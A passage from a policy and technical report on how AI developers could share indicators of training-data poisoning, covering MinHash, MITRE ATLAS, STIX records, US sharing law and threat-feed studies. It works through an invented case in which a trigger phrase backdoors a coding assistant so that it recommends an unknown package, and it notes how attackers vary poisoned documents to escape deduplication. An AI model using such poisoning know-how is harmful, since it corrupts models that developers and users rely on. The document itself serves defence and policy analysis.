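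Comparing full lists of sequences would be slow, and the developer who found the poison would have to share its text. A similarity hash called MinHash avoids both problems. It gives every sequence a random-looking number and keeps only the smallest for each document. In the second example, each of the 110 sequences is equally likely to have the smallest number. The numbers kept for the two documents match only if that sequence is one of the 90 they share, so the probability of a match is 90/110, the same as the Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with 128 different numberings gives each document a list of 128 numbers, and about 105 of them should match. Both developers must use the same numberings, the same sequence length and the same rules for punctuation and capital letters.

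A review by Krawczyk and colleagues describes several other similarity hashes, including TLSH, which comes from malware analysis. Another method, deep hashing, uses a neural network to give each item a short string of ones and zeros. Items with similar meanings should get strings that differ in only a few places, so deep hashing might catch a paraphrase that MinHash would probably miss. The review doesn't test any of these methods on poisoned data.

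Similarities between the files helped investigators connect them in the 2020 ransomware case. According to MITRE ATLAS (2026), the variants' code was between 74% and 98% similar, and the text inside the files was equivalent. They also had the same compile time, which is when software turned the source code into a program. The SHA-256 hash of one variant would not have led investigators to the others.

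A similarity hash may miss other documents by the same attacker. Developers often remove near-copies before training, so an attacker who wants 250 documents in the data has a reason to make them different from one another. The trigger may then be the only text the documents share.

### Describing the method with ATLAS

ATLAS gives organisations a common vocabulary for attack methods. Each technique has a name, a number and a description, and belongs to one or more tactics. Tactics are the attacker's goals at different stages, such as getting into a system or keeping access to it. In September 2025, ATLAS had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. MITRE now publishes updates every month (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*).

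MITRE ATLAS lists Training Data Poisoning as AML.T0020. The entry covers adding, removing or changing examples, altering labels, and manipulating the way an organisation collects data or feedback. MITRE rates the technique's maturity, or the level of evidence for its use, as "realized". According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), this level is for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents, while the lowest level, "feasible", is for techniques that have worked in research.

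Case studies divide an attack into steps and link each step to a technique. The ransomware case has four steps, ending with Training Data Poisoning. MITRE ATLAS classifies this case as an "incident". It classifies the study in which Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains as an "exercise" because researchers carried it out.

The details in ATLAS need checking against the original sources. For the expired-domain study, ATLAS gives 0.01% as the share of data an attacker needs to poison, but 0.00025% was enough in one of the researchers' tests. ATLAS also presents Tay as a clear case of poisoned training data, although the evidence is uncertain.

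ATLAS names and numbers can change too. AML.T0020 used to be called Poison Training Data. MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* gives that technique the number AML.T0019, but the July 2026 version of ATLAS lists the publishing step of the expired-domain case under AML.T0115.000. A report that cites ATLAS should therefore give the version.

The entry for a technique also links to general defences. PromptRiskDB's *Poison Training Data*, a copy of an earlier version, includes recording the data's provenance, cleaning the data and testing the finished model. This is reasonable advice, but another developer needs indicators to find the poison from a particular attack.

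### Putting it in a STIX record

STIX 2.1 (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard format that lets one organisation's software read another's threat intelligence. In a STIX record, an indicator object holds a pattern to search for and the date from which it applies, an attack-pattern object describes an attack method, and a relationship object connects the two. Organisations can send several objects together as a bundle. STIX has standard ways to write file hashes and domains, and organisations can include a trigger phrase as a text-search rule.

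MITRE based the records in its AI incident-sharing programme on a STIX bundle, as Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) explain in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*. They want the records to cover the affected AI components, the wider system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. MITRE has also published ATLAS in STIX, so a record can link directly to the ATLAS entry for a technique.

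### An invented case

*The companies, names and numbers in this case are fictional.*

Developer A makes a coding assistant. A tester notices that it recommends an unknown software package called Fernlatch when a question contains the words "copper lantern protocol". Developer A asks the assistant 200 programming questions with the phrase and the same 200 without it. The assistant recommends Fernlatch in 184 of the answers to questions with the phrase and in none of the others.

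A searches its fine-tuning data and finds the phrase in 305 tutorials, all from one website. After A retrains the model without them, the assistant no longer recommends Fernlatch. When A instead removes 305 random documents and retrains, it still does so 181 times out of 200. A can now be fairly confident that the tutorials caused the behaviour, and prepares this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
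| Technique | Training Data Poisoning, AML.T0020, ATLAS version 2026.07 |
| Affected component | Fine-tuning set of web tutorials, collected from February to April 2026 |
| Affected system and users | Coding assistant in internal testing; no customers |
| Attacker | Unknown |
| Detection | Tester's report; 184 of 200 answers affected with the trigger, none without it |
| Indicator: trigger | "copper lantern protocol" |
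| Indicator: domain | quillmoor.example, from 2 February to 20 April 2026 |
| Indicator: exact hashes | SHA-256 hashes of the text of 305 tutorials |
| Indicator: similarity hashes | MinHash lists for the same tutorials, with the settings used |
| Method | Working tutorials that all recommend the same unknown package |
| Confidence | High that the tutorials caused the behaviour; low that the site's owner wrote them |

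Developer B receives the record and searches its own collection of 100 million documents:

1. **Exact hashes:** B finds no matches. Its software left the sites' menus in the text, while A's removed them.
2. **Similarity hashes:** B finds 190 documents with an estimated similarity above 0.8.
3. **Trigger phrase:** B finds 241 documents, including the previous 190. Of these, 233 come from quillmoor.example, three come from a site that A didn't know about, and five are harmless forum posts about a board game.
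4. **Domain:** B finds 260 pages from quillmoor.example, of which 27 don't contain the phrase. They may be there to make the site look genuine, or they may contain a second trigger.

B reads the 268 documents it has found, which also protects it against false indicators an attacker might have planted. It removes all 260 pages from the first site and the three from the second. It then tests its existing model with the phrase, in case an earlier training run used the same pages, and tells A about the second site.

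Without the record, B would have had to screen for an unknown attack, with far more false alarms.

### When the search fails

B was lucky that it had collected the same tutorials and that they contained an unusual phrase. The search would go differently without either:

| Check | B has different data | The poison has no recognisable text |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Fails | Finds identical copies only |
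| Similarity hash | Fails unless the attacker reused the text | Finds near-copies only |
| Trigger phrase | Fails unless the attacker reused the phrase | Fails |
| Domain or account | Fails unless the attacker reused it | Works if B recorded its sources |
| Testing B's model with the trigger | Works if the same backdoor reached B another way | Fails if there is no trigger |

If B has different data, finding no matches may mean that it has no poison from this attack. But the attacker might also have reached B through another website with another phrase, and B can't tell from the search which is true. The most useful part of the record is then the method, which B could use to look for unknown packages that many pages on a single site recommend. A company that bought a finished model can still test it with the phrase.

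Some attacks from earlier experiments would leave A with little text to share. The trigger in Clarke and colleagues' experiment was the name Michael, which would match very many harmless documents. Furukawa and Oprea's data-leaking attack used ordinary mathematics questions. In cases like these, the best indicator is probably the account, supplier or dataset version that the examples came from. Draganov and colleagues' attack had no trigger, but a developer who discovered it could still share the questions that revealed the model's hidden preference, so that others could test their own models with them.

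### What to leave out

Training documents and users' conversations can contain names, email addresses and medical details. Recipients rarely need these to search for poison, so A should remove them before sharing examples. An account name is harder to leave out because it may be the best indicator, but it may also identify the innocent owner of a stolen account. A can reduce the harm by sharing the name with few people and stating that it doesn't know who used the account.

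Hashing doesn't always hide personal data. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so anyone with an ordinary computer can hash them all and see which one matches the shared hash. Hashes of long documents are much safer, unless the recipient already has the document.

A record can also expose trade secrets. A list of sources could show competitors which sites A collects, which companies it buys data from and how it divides its training into stages. The MITRE programme addresses this by anonymising the records and limiting them to technical information. However, removing too much makes it hard for others to judge their own risk. A could give ranges instead of exact figures, for instance that the model has one to ten billion parameters and that less than 1% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned.

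Copycats would benefit most from complete poisoned documents, a list of the filters those documents passed, and the number of documents needed for the attack to work. The organisation receiving the report can search its data without any of these. Whether to share the trigger is harder to decide, because the recipient needs it for the search, but anyone else who learns it can use the backdoor in every affected model.

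A could share only a hash of the trigger, and B could hash every three-word sequence in its data and look for a match. This would hide the phrase from casual readers but not from a determined attacker, because 10,000 common words make only a trillion possible three-word phrases, and a modern graphics card could hash them all in well under a day. It would be safer for A to give the phrase only to developers who need to search for it, and to publish it once they have repaired or withdrawn the affected models.

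## Who shares this information now, and under what rules?

In the invented case, developer A sent its record to developer B. Real companies need a group that both belong to, rules about what the recipient may do with the record, and some confidence that sharing it won't lead to a lawsuit. The leading AI developers have a working channel whose terms explicitly include data poisoning, but it is not publicly known whether any of them has used it to warn the others about a poisoned dataset.

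### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that develop the most capable AI models. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about the risks of such models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, they share information about:

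- weaknesses in models, with data poisoning and jailbreaks among the examples
- threats, such as possible attackers, their methods and technical indicators
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon

Developer A's record would fit easily. The 305 tutorials are a case of data poisoning, and the website's domain is an indicator.

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, testing models, fixing weaknesses in a company's own systems and improving defences against known attacks. It again gives data poisoning as an example of such an attack. Developer B could therefore use A's record to search its own data for the trigger, but not to learn which websites A collects and copy those choices to build a better coding assistant. Such a rule is hard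 to enforce because an engineer who has read a competitor's list of sources can't forget it.

The Forum's February 2026 report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, covers the first year of the agreement. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or dangerous work. In May it added that the exchanges had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. Neither report gives the number of exchanges or describes a case of poisoning. Members may still have shared one, but outsiders can't check how well the arrangement works.

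The small membership helps participants trust one another, but it leaves out many organisations that could act on a warning. None of the six is primarily a publisher of public datasets or a labelling contractor, and no Chinese developer takes part. The publisher of a poisoned public dataset can do more than any single developer to stop the poison from spreading. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other companies that develop advanced models.

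### MITRE's AI Incident Sharing

MITRE's programme has a broader membership. When MITRE (2024) launched AI Incident Sharing in October 2024, its partners in the wider project included banks, a hospital company, security companies and the chipmaker Intel. Microsoft was the only partner that also belongs to the Forum.

Anyone can report an incident through a public website. MITRE then considers admitting that person's organisation to a trusted group that receives anonymised reports about attacks and accidents involving AI systems. The launch announcement doesn't mention poisoning, but MITRE built the programme around ATLAS, which lists Training Data Poisoning as a technique.

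Only members of the trusted group see the reports, so it is unclear how many concern poisoned data. The programme is also meant for incidents in deployed systems, so it might not cover the backdoor that Developer A found in internal testing. Anonymity could also be a difficulty, because a recipient can search for a trigger phrase without knowing who reported it, but may want to ask how the reporter prepared the text before hashing it.

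### The CISA playbook

In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is CISA's partnership with companies and with other US and foreign agencies. CISA describes the playbook as a set of voluntary processes for sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. The playbook also explains the legal protections and what CISA does with the information it receives. Its introduction mentions model poisoning and data manipulation as threats to AI systems.

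The playbook is a procedure rather than a collection of indicators, and CISA's announcement gives no examples of information partners have exchanged. A company with few contacts in the AI industry could still benefit from reporting to CISA, because the agency can pass a warning to others.

Organisations that share threat intelligence often use the Traffic Light Protocol to show how far a recipient may pass it on. Red information is only for the individuals who receive it. Amber information may also go to others in their organisation and to its clients if they need it, while "amber+strict" excludes the clients. Green information may circulate within the wider security community, and clear information may be shared with anyone. Developer A could mark the tutorials' hashes green and the trigger phrase amber+strict. B's engineers could then search for the phrase, but they couldn't tell B's customers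 about it.

### The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations associated with chipmaker NVIDIA, proposed another channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a draft plan in which organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, notify anyone affected and analyse the causes together. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and advice for everyone. Its governance would prevent any single supplier from controlling the findings.

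The alliance is mainly concerned with AI agents that do things they shouldn't, and the draft principles don't mention poisoning. They do cover "supply chain dependencies", which could include a dataset from another company. At the time of the announcement, SAFE consisted of a draft and an open request for proposals, so it had no exchanges to report.

The plan to collect near misses would be especially useful against poisoning. If a developer finds poisoned pages before training, nobody is harmed and the developer has little reason to publish the finding. But the same pages may already be in another company's data.

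### Two bodies called AI-ISAC

Companies in an industry exchange threat intelligence through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). Finance, health care and water each have one. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, which the Department of Homeland Security would set up with the Commerce Department's AI centre and the Office of the National Cyber Director. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

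In February 2026, CISA official Nick Andersen said that the plan for the government's AI-ISAC was still "a pre-decisional memo" with no timeline, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. There has been no sign of a launch since, and the center has no known members or exchanges of information. The Action Plan describes the center's subject only as AI security threats, which could include poisoning.

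Andersen said officials wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's information-sharing center, supports more sharing but argues that nothing stops the government from sending intelligence about AI threats to existing ISACs today. This is a reasonable objection to waiting for a new body, but ISACs mostly deal with companies' security teams, and warnings about data poisoning also have to reach the people who collect and prepare training data.

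A private organisation already uses the same name as the center that the Action Plan calls for, but it is not that center. The International Association of Certified ISAOs (IACI), whose members are similar information-sharing organisations, announced it in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). IACI says the organisation is open to infrastructure operators, government agencies, companies and universities. There are no publicly known cases of the organisation's members exchanging information about poisoned training data.

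### GOLD EAGLE and the White House task force

The US government opened a different channel in July 2026. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes GOLD EAGLE as a clearinghouse for finding, confirming and fixing software vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure with the help of advanced AI. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it, and companies take part voluntarily. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that it has already started receiving vulnerability information.

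GOLD EAGLE uses AI to find weaknesses in other software, so it isn't designed to deal with attacks on AI training data. A patch can usually fix a software vulnerability, but not a poisoned model.

In October 2026, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that the task force will coordinate the government's work with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. Its three subcommittees deal with infrastructure operators, incident reporting and response, and law enforcement.

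On 12 November, members of the task force considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. They also discussed standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. They adopted no rule and created no new legal protection.

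So far the task force is a place to coordinate policy, and there is no public evidence that companies use it to exchange indicators. It is also unclear how it will work with CISA. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, notes that CISA has long experience working with infrastructure operators but has been missing from public discussions of the task force.

### Arrangements outside the United States

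Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, including France, Canada, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. The promise would cover an alert about a poisoned model that had caused serious harm, but it might not cover a warning about poison that a developer had caught before training. No exchanges under the call are publicly known.

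In the European Union, Article 29 of the NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law from 2022, requires member states to let organisations in important sectors voluntarily share information about indicators of compromise, vulnerabilities, attackers' methods and near misses. The article doesn't mention training-data poisoning, but a website that serves poisoned pages could reasonably count as an indicator. Organisations share this information in private groups, so there is little public evidence of whether any of it concerns AI training data.

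Governments also share advice about methods, as in the May 2025 guidance on protecting AI data. Developers can learn from such guidance what kinds of attack to prepare for, but it doesn't include the domain or trigger from a recent case.

### Voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting

All the channels above are voluntary. Mandatory incident reporting has a different purpose, as the Forum explains in its May 2026 brief. Companies share information with one another continuously to prevent future attacks. A company files an incident report because an event meets a legal definition, and the report usually goes only to a government authority. The authority may use it to supervise the company, and other developers may never see it.

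Several laws require such reports, but poisoned data often won't meet their definitions:

- **US critical infrastructure:** A 2022 law known as CIRCIA will require operators to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours. ExecutiveGov reports that the final regulations had not taken effect and that the government had delayed them until May 2026.
- **California:** Under a law in force since January 2026, large AI developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". One example is tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury.
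- **European Union:** Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act defines these by their consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure.

Developer A would probably not have to report its case under any of these rules, because its assistant had no customers and the only result was a wrong recommendation in a test. It might have to report if an attacker had used the backdoor to shut down a hospital's computers. Mandatory reporting is therefore more likely to reveal successful attacks than poison that developers find in time, even though other developers most need to hear about early finds.

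The Forum warns that companies will share less if a voluntary exchange can trigger a duty to report. It recommends defining reportable incidents precisely, with input from the companies that would have to report them. Those companies include the Forum's own members, who have an interest in narrow definitions. But the concern about sharing is reasonable, because an engineer who suspects poisoning on weak evidence may keep quiet if raising the suspicion starts a legal deadline.

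### What the 2015 Act protects

A company that shares threat intelligence faces legal risks. A website's owner could sue if the company wrongly names the site as a source of poisoned data, or a customer could claim that the company searched or disclosed private data. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (sometimes called CISA 2015) reduces these risks. The act is separate from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is also known as CISA.

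The Act allows private organisations to share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another and with the government. Under the U.S. Code, courts must dismiss lawsuits against private entities for sharing or receiving them, or for monitoring information systems, if the entities followed the Act's rules. For example, before sharing an indicator, an organisation must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

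Recipients must also protect what they receive and, under the U.S. Code, obey lawful restrictions that the sender sets. If developer A says that developer B may use the trigger only to search B's own data and test B's own models, B has to comply.

The Act doesn't require anyone to share information. A federal agency can't use it to demand information from a company, and can't withhold indicators from a company because that company has provided none. The Act also preserves contracts and trade secrets, which matters when a developer licenses training data from a supplier. If A's licence forbids it to disclose any of the supplied text, the Act doesn't override that term. A may then have to ask the supplier's permission, or share only hashes if the contract allows that.

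The Act doesn't change other countries' laws. A developer that sends European users' personal data to a competitor still has to comply with European privacy law, even if the Act protects it in American courts.

### Would the Act cover a poisoned dataset?

The Act doesn't mention AI training data. It would cover many warnings about poisoned data, but whether it covers a particular one could depend on how the poison got in.

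The U.S. Code (2017) defines an indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" any item on a list that includes security vulnerabilities and methods of defeating a security control. A description of how poisoned pages got past a screen could fit if the screen counts as a security control. The list also includes the harm from an incident and "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", unless another law forbids disclosing that attribute. That last category is broad enough to cover a trigger phrase, a domain or a file hash, if the poisoning itself is a cybersecurity threat.

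The law defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. Integrity means nobody has improperly changed the information. The definition excludes speech protected by the US Constitution and actions that only violate a consumer service's terms.

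These exclusions cause more difficulty for poison on the open web than for an ordinary break-in. There is little case law on training data, so the following answers are plausible readings of the definition:

| How the poison got into the data | Is it a cybersecurity threat under the Act? |
|---|---|
| An intruder altered a stored dataset | Almost certainly, because the intruder changed information without permission |
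| A contractor secretly planted a backdoor | Probably, although the contractor had permission to edit the data |
| Someone bought an expired domain and replaced images listed in a dataset | Probably, if the aim was to corrupt models |
| Someone posted text containing a trigger in public comment sections | Unclear, because breaking a site's terms is not enough by itself |
| Someone published false political claims on their own website | Doubtful, because the Constitution may protect the claims |

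The purpose of a page that contains a trigger phrase may be hard to prove, since it could be an attack, a joke or a researcher's test. The Act's definition of an indicator includes anomalous activity that "appears to indicate" a vulnerability, so a company doesn't always need proof before sharing information. But it's unclear from that wording whether an odd web page is a cybersecurity threat.

Even where the Act applies, it probably wouldn't cover the whole dataset. To identify the poison, Developer A needs to share the trigger, domain and hashes, and perhaps some of the 305 tutorials. It has no similar reason to send thousands of clean examples from the same fine-tuning set. A recipient might want clean examples to test a screen, but A would need another legal basis for sharing them.

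A's search rule could qualify separately as a defensive measure. The U.S. Code (2024) defines this as a technique or other measure, applied to an information system or the information on it, that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat. The definition excludes measures that substantially harm somebody else's system, so a program that searches for poisoned pages would fit much better than one that attacks the website hosting them.

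### The expiry date of 11 December 2026

Congress gave the 2015 Act an expiry date and has since extended it for short periods. A law approved on 2 September 2026 moved the date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

In the final week, on 8 December, members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the Act again. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending bill*, describes the bill as bipartisan. It had not yet become law. The Act has already lapsed several times in the past two years.

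*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. The dispute isn't mainly about AI. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a renewal lasting several years. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want protection until 2035 and have asked Congress to put it in the annual defence bill. Paul will leave the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027, which could make a longer renewal easier.

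If the Act expires, companies may still share information where other laws allow it, and information shared while the Act was in force keeps its protection. But new exchanges would lose the Act's protection from lawsuits and its antitrust exemption. Lawyers might then want to review each exchange, which could delay a warning while other developers are still training on the same data.

Another government forum already lacks such protection. The Department of Homeland Security closed CIPAC, a council where infrastructure companies could discuss threats with officials, and later replaced it with ANCHOR-CI. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that ANCHOR-CI omits the liability protections that companies had valued most. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, argues that the government needs to fix this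 if it wants companies to discuss sensitive incidents.

### The antitrust concern

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. Members of the Forum compete for customers, staff and data, so a meeting about poisoned datasets could become an antitrust problem if they also discussed prices, launch dates or which suppliers to use. Even a technical record that lists a company's data sources could reveal its plans.

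Under the 2015 Act (U.S. Code, 2020), private companies don't violate antitrust law by exchanging threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or by helping one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. The exemption doesn't cover price-fixing, dividing up a market, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or future business plans.

The exclusion of boycotts could matter after a poisoning attack. Suppose six developers learn that a data supplier has sold them poisoned text. Each can examine the evidence and decide independently to stop buying from the supplier. If they agree to stop together, the supplier could argue that they have organised a boycott, especially if the supplier was innocent and one of the developers sells competing data. A warning is therefore safer if it describes the evidence and leaves each recipient to choose its own response.

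The Forum tries to reduce the antitrust risk by limiting the subjects members may share information about and the purposes they may use it for. It says that its legal and technical systems protect intellectual property and ensure that members comply with antitrust law, but it gives few details of how they work. The Forum needs its own rules even while the 2015 Act is in force, because the Act covers only part of what members share. A poisoned dataset may qualify as a cybersecurity threat, but a test showing that a new model is unusually good at biology probably doesn't.

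Sharing purely technical indicators probably carries little antitrust risk even without the Act. In 2014, before Congress passed it, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually very technical and quite different from prices or business plans. Trigger phrases and file hashes fit that description well, but a detailed account of how a company selects its training data may not.

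## Does sharing help, and can shared intelligence itself be poisoned?

There is no publicly known case of shared intelligence stopping a poisoning attack on an AI model. Outsiders could easily miss a success, because a developer who removes poisoned pages before training has no incident to report and may have received the warning in confidence. The closest public example is LAION's use of hashes from other organisations to remove illegal images from its dataset. A developer could search for known poison in the same way.

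The rest of the evidence comes from ordinary cybersecurity, where companies have exchanged indicators for many years. Researchers and government auditors have measured some of the results.

### What threat feeds miss

A threat feed is a regularly updated list of indicators. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of network addresses and eight feeds of malware hashes. Most of the addresses appeared in only one feed, including 73% of those used to scan the internet for weaknesses, 88% of those used to guess passwords, and more than 97% of those in the other four categories. The largest hash feed had 944,257 hashes, almost none of which were in the other seven.

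Low overlap could be a reason to share, since each feed adds something the others lack, but it could also mean that all the feeds together cover only a small part of what attackers do. Li and colleagues checked this for scanning, using a large block of mostly unused addresses that records the address of any scanner that reaches it. In three months it recorded about 20.7 million scanning addresses, and the feeds together listed less than 2% of them. Even among the more active scanners, the feeds listed only about 10%.

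The feeds also contained mistakes. Of the 47 address feeds, 21 included addresses of very popular websites, such as GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. A company that automatically blocked every address in those feeds could have cut its staff off from sites they needed. Some hash feeds included harmless programs, such as the Windows calculator, although known software made up less than 1% of every hash feed.

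Expensive feeds have gaps too. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, studied two leading vendors in a market where such services cost about $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For the 22 groups of attackers that both vendors said they tracked, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators appeared in both feeds. When an indicator did appear in both, one vendor listed it about a month after the other, on average.

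The researchers also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid intelligence. These customers worried less about gaps in coverage than about wasting their analysts' time, so they preferred short, carefully chosen lists.

A month's delay in sharing a warning is serious when an attacker is already inside a network, but it matters less for training data if the warning arrives before training starts. Even an old warning can help a developer clean up stored data.

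The most encouraging evidence comes from the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group that published a list of malicious domains during the pandemic. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) found that existing detection services already covered 58.4% of the domains when the coalition listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. However, COVID-19-related domains made up at most 3.6% of the list, which had drifted towards general abuse such as phishing. A specialist group can apparently find threats that general services miss, as long as it keeps to its subject.

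### The US government's automated scheme

Since 2016, the US agency CISA has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that passes indicators between participants' computers. These figures come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security:

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
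|---|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The totals depended heavily on single participants. The total fell in 2022 because a federal partner that had shared about nine million items stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 mainly because a security platform joined in March and supplied 89% of the items available to all participants. Without that platform, the 2024 total would have been less than 2.3 million. An exchange among six AI developers could be just as vulnerable to losing one large contributor.

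None of these figures measures how many attacks the service stopped. The auditors asked 135 participants for their views, but only ten replied. The participants they interviewed found the service useful, but satisfied users may have been more likely to answer.

Other audits report mixed results. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* reports that participation and volume grew in 2019 and 2020, but the quality of the information was "not always adequate" for identifying and mitigating threats. In IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), inspectors general from several departments found that federal sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024, but the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not use AIS to receive indicators.

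### Why a company might keep quiet

A company that shares a warning has to spend staff time and legal fees on it, and may embarrass itself or reveal how it trains its models. Most of the benefit goes to its competitors. Suppose developers A and B have each found a different poisoned website. Sharing costs the sender 3 units, and each warning is worth 5 to the recipient (the numbers are invented):

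| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 3, B gains 5 |
| **A withholds** | A gains 5, B loses 3 | Neither gains anything |

Whatever B does, A is 3 units better off if it withholds its warning, and the same is true for B. If both withhold, neither gains anything, although each would have gained 2 if both had shared. The loss is greater in a larger group. With six members, sending a warning still leaves its sender 3 units worse off, but the other five gain a total of 25.

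Developers that expect to deal with each other again have more reason to share. Suppose A and B both stop sharing for good as soon as either one withholds, and let p be the probability that each round is followed by another. A developer that always shares can expect to gain 2/(1 − p) in total, while one that withholds gains 5 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is therefore better if p exceeds 0.6.

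If developers rarely find poisoned data, they may not expect enough future warnings to make sharing worthwhile. An exchange that also covers jailbreaks and software flaws, as the Frontier Model Forum's does, gives its members more to lose by being excluded. But one company can respond to another's silence only if it knows that the other had something to share, and companies rarely know what their competitors have found in their own data.

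A more direct solution is to reduce the risks of sharing. The 2015 Act's protection from lawsuits helps, and cryptography can reduce what the sender has to reveal. *Survey and Analysis of DNS Filtering Components* (2024) describes a proposal for organisations that are afraid of exposing business or personal data. The proposal uses private set intersection, which lets two parties find the items they have in common without showing each other the rest. B could learn which of A's hashes match its own documents without seeing A's full list or revealing its own collection. However, the basic form of this method finds only exact matches.

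### The case for a dedicated AI body

Two papers from the summer of 2026 argue that existing arrangements are not enough. In *AI Integrity*, published in June, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommended an AI-ISAC for leading US developers, data center operators and security agencies such as the NSA and FBI. The agencies would warn companies about hostile groups and current operations, and the companies would report incidents and new attack methods.

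Banerjee and Aarne think the centre proposed in the government's AI Action Plan is too narrow because it focuses on infrastructure operators that use AI, not on the companies that develop it. They also want an explicit legal safe harbour for sharing information about attacks such as data poisoning, because existing antitrust protections may not cover such sharing.

For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society ranked possible ways to improve AI security. Information and incident sharing came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The paper names data poisoning as one of the threats that developers have in common. It argues that when one company discovers an attack, others often don't learn of it until it happens again, and that warnings must be shared quickly because AI systems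 change within months.

Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could bring the company business. This conflict of interest is more relevant to the paper's advice on testing and auditing than to its advice on sharing.

Gekker and colleagues suggest charging membership fees, or making access depend on reporting, to discourage members from taking information without contributing any. But if members have to submit a certain number of indicators, some may send worthless ones. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) proposes scoring contributions on correctness, relevance, utility and uniqueness instead. It measures correctness by comparing a contributor's labels with a reference dataset. This is practical for malware, but there are too few confirmed cases of poisoning to build a good one.

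Both papers point to ISACs in other industries as models. The measurements of ordinary threat feeds suggest a similar body for AI could provide useful warnings but would probably miss most attacks.

### Objections to a new body

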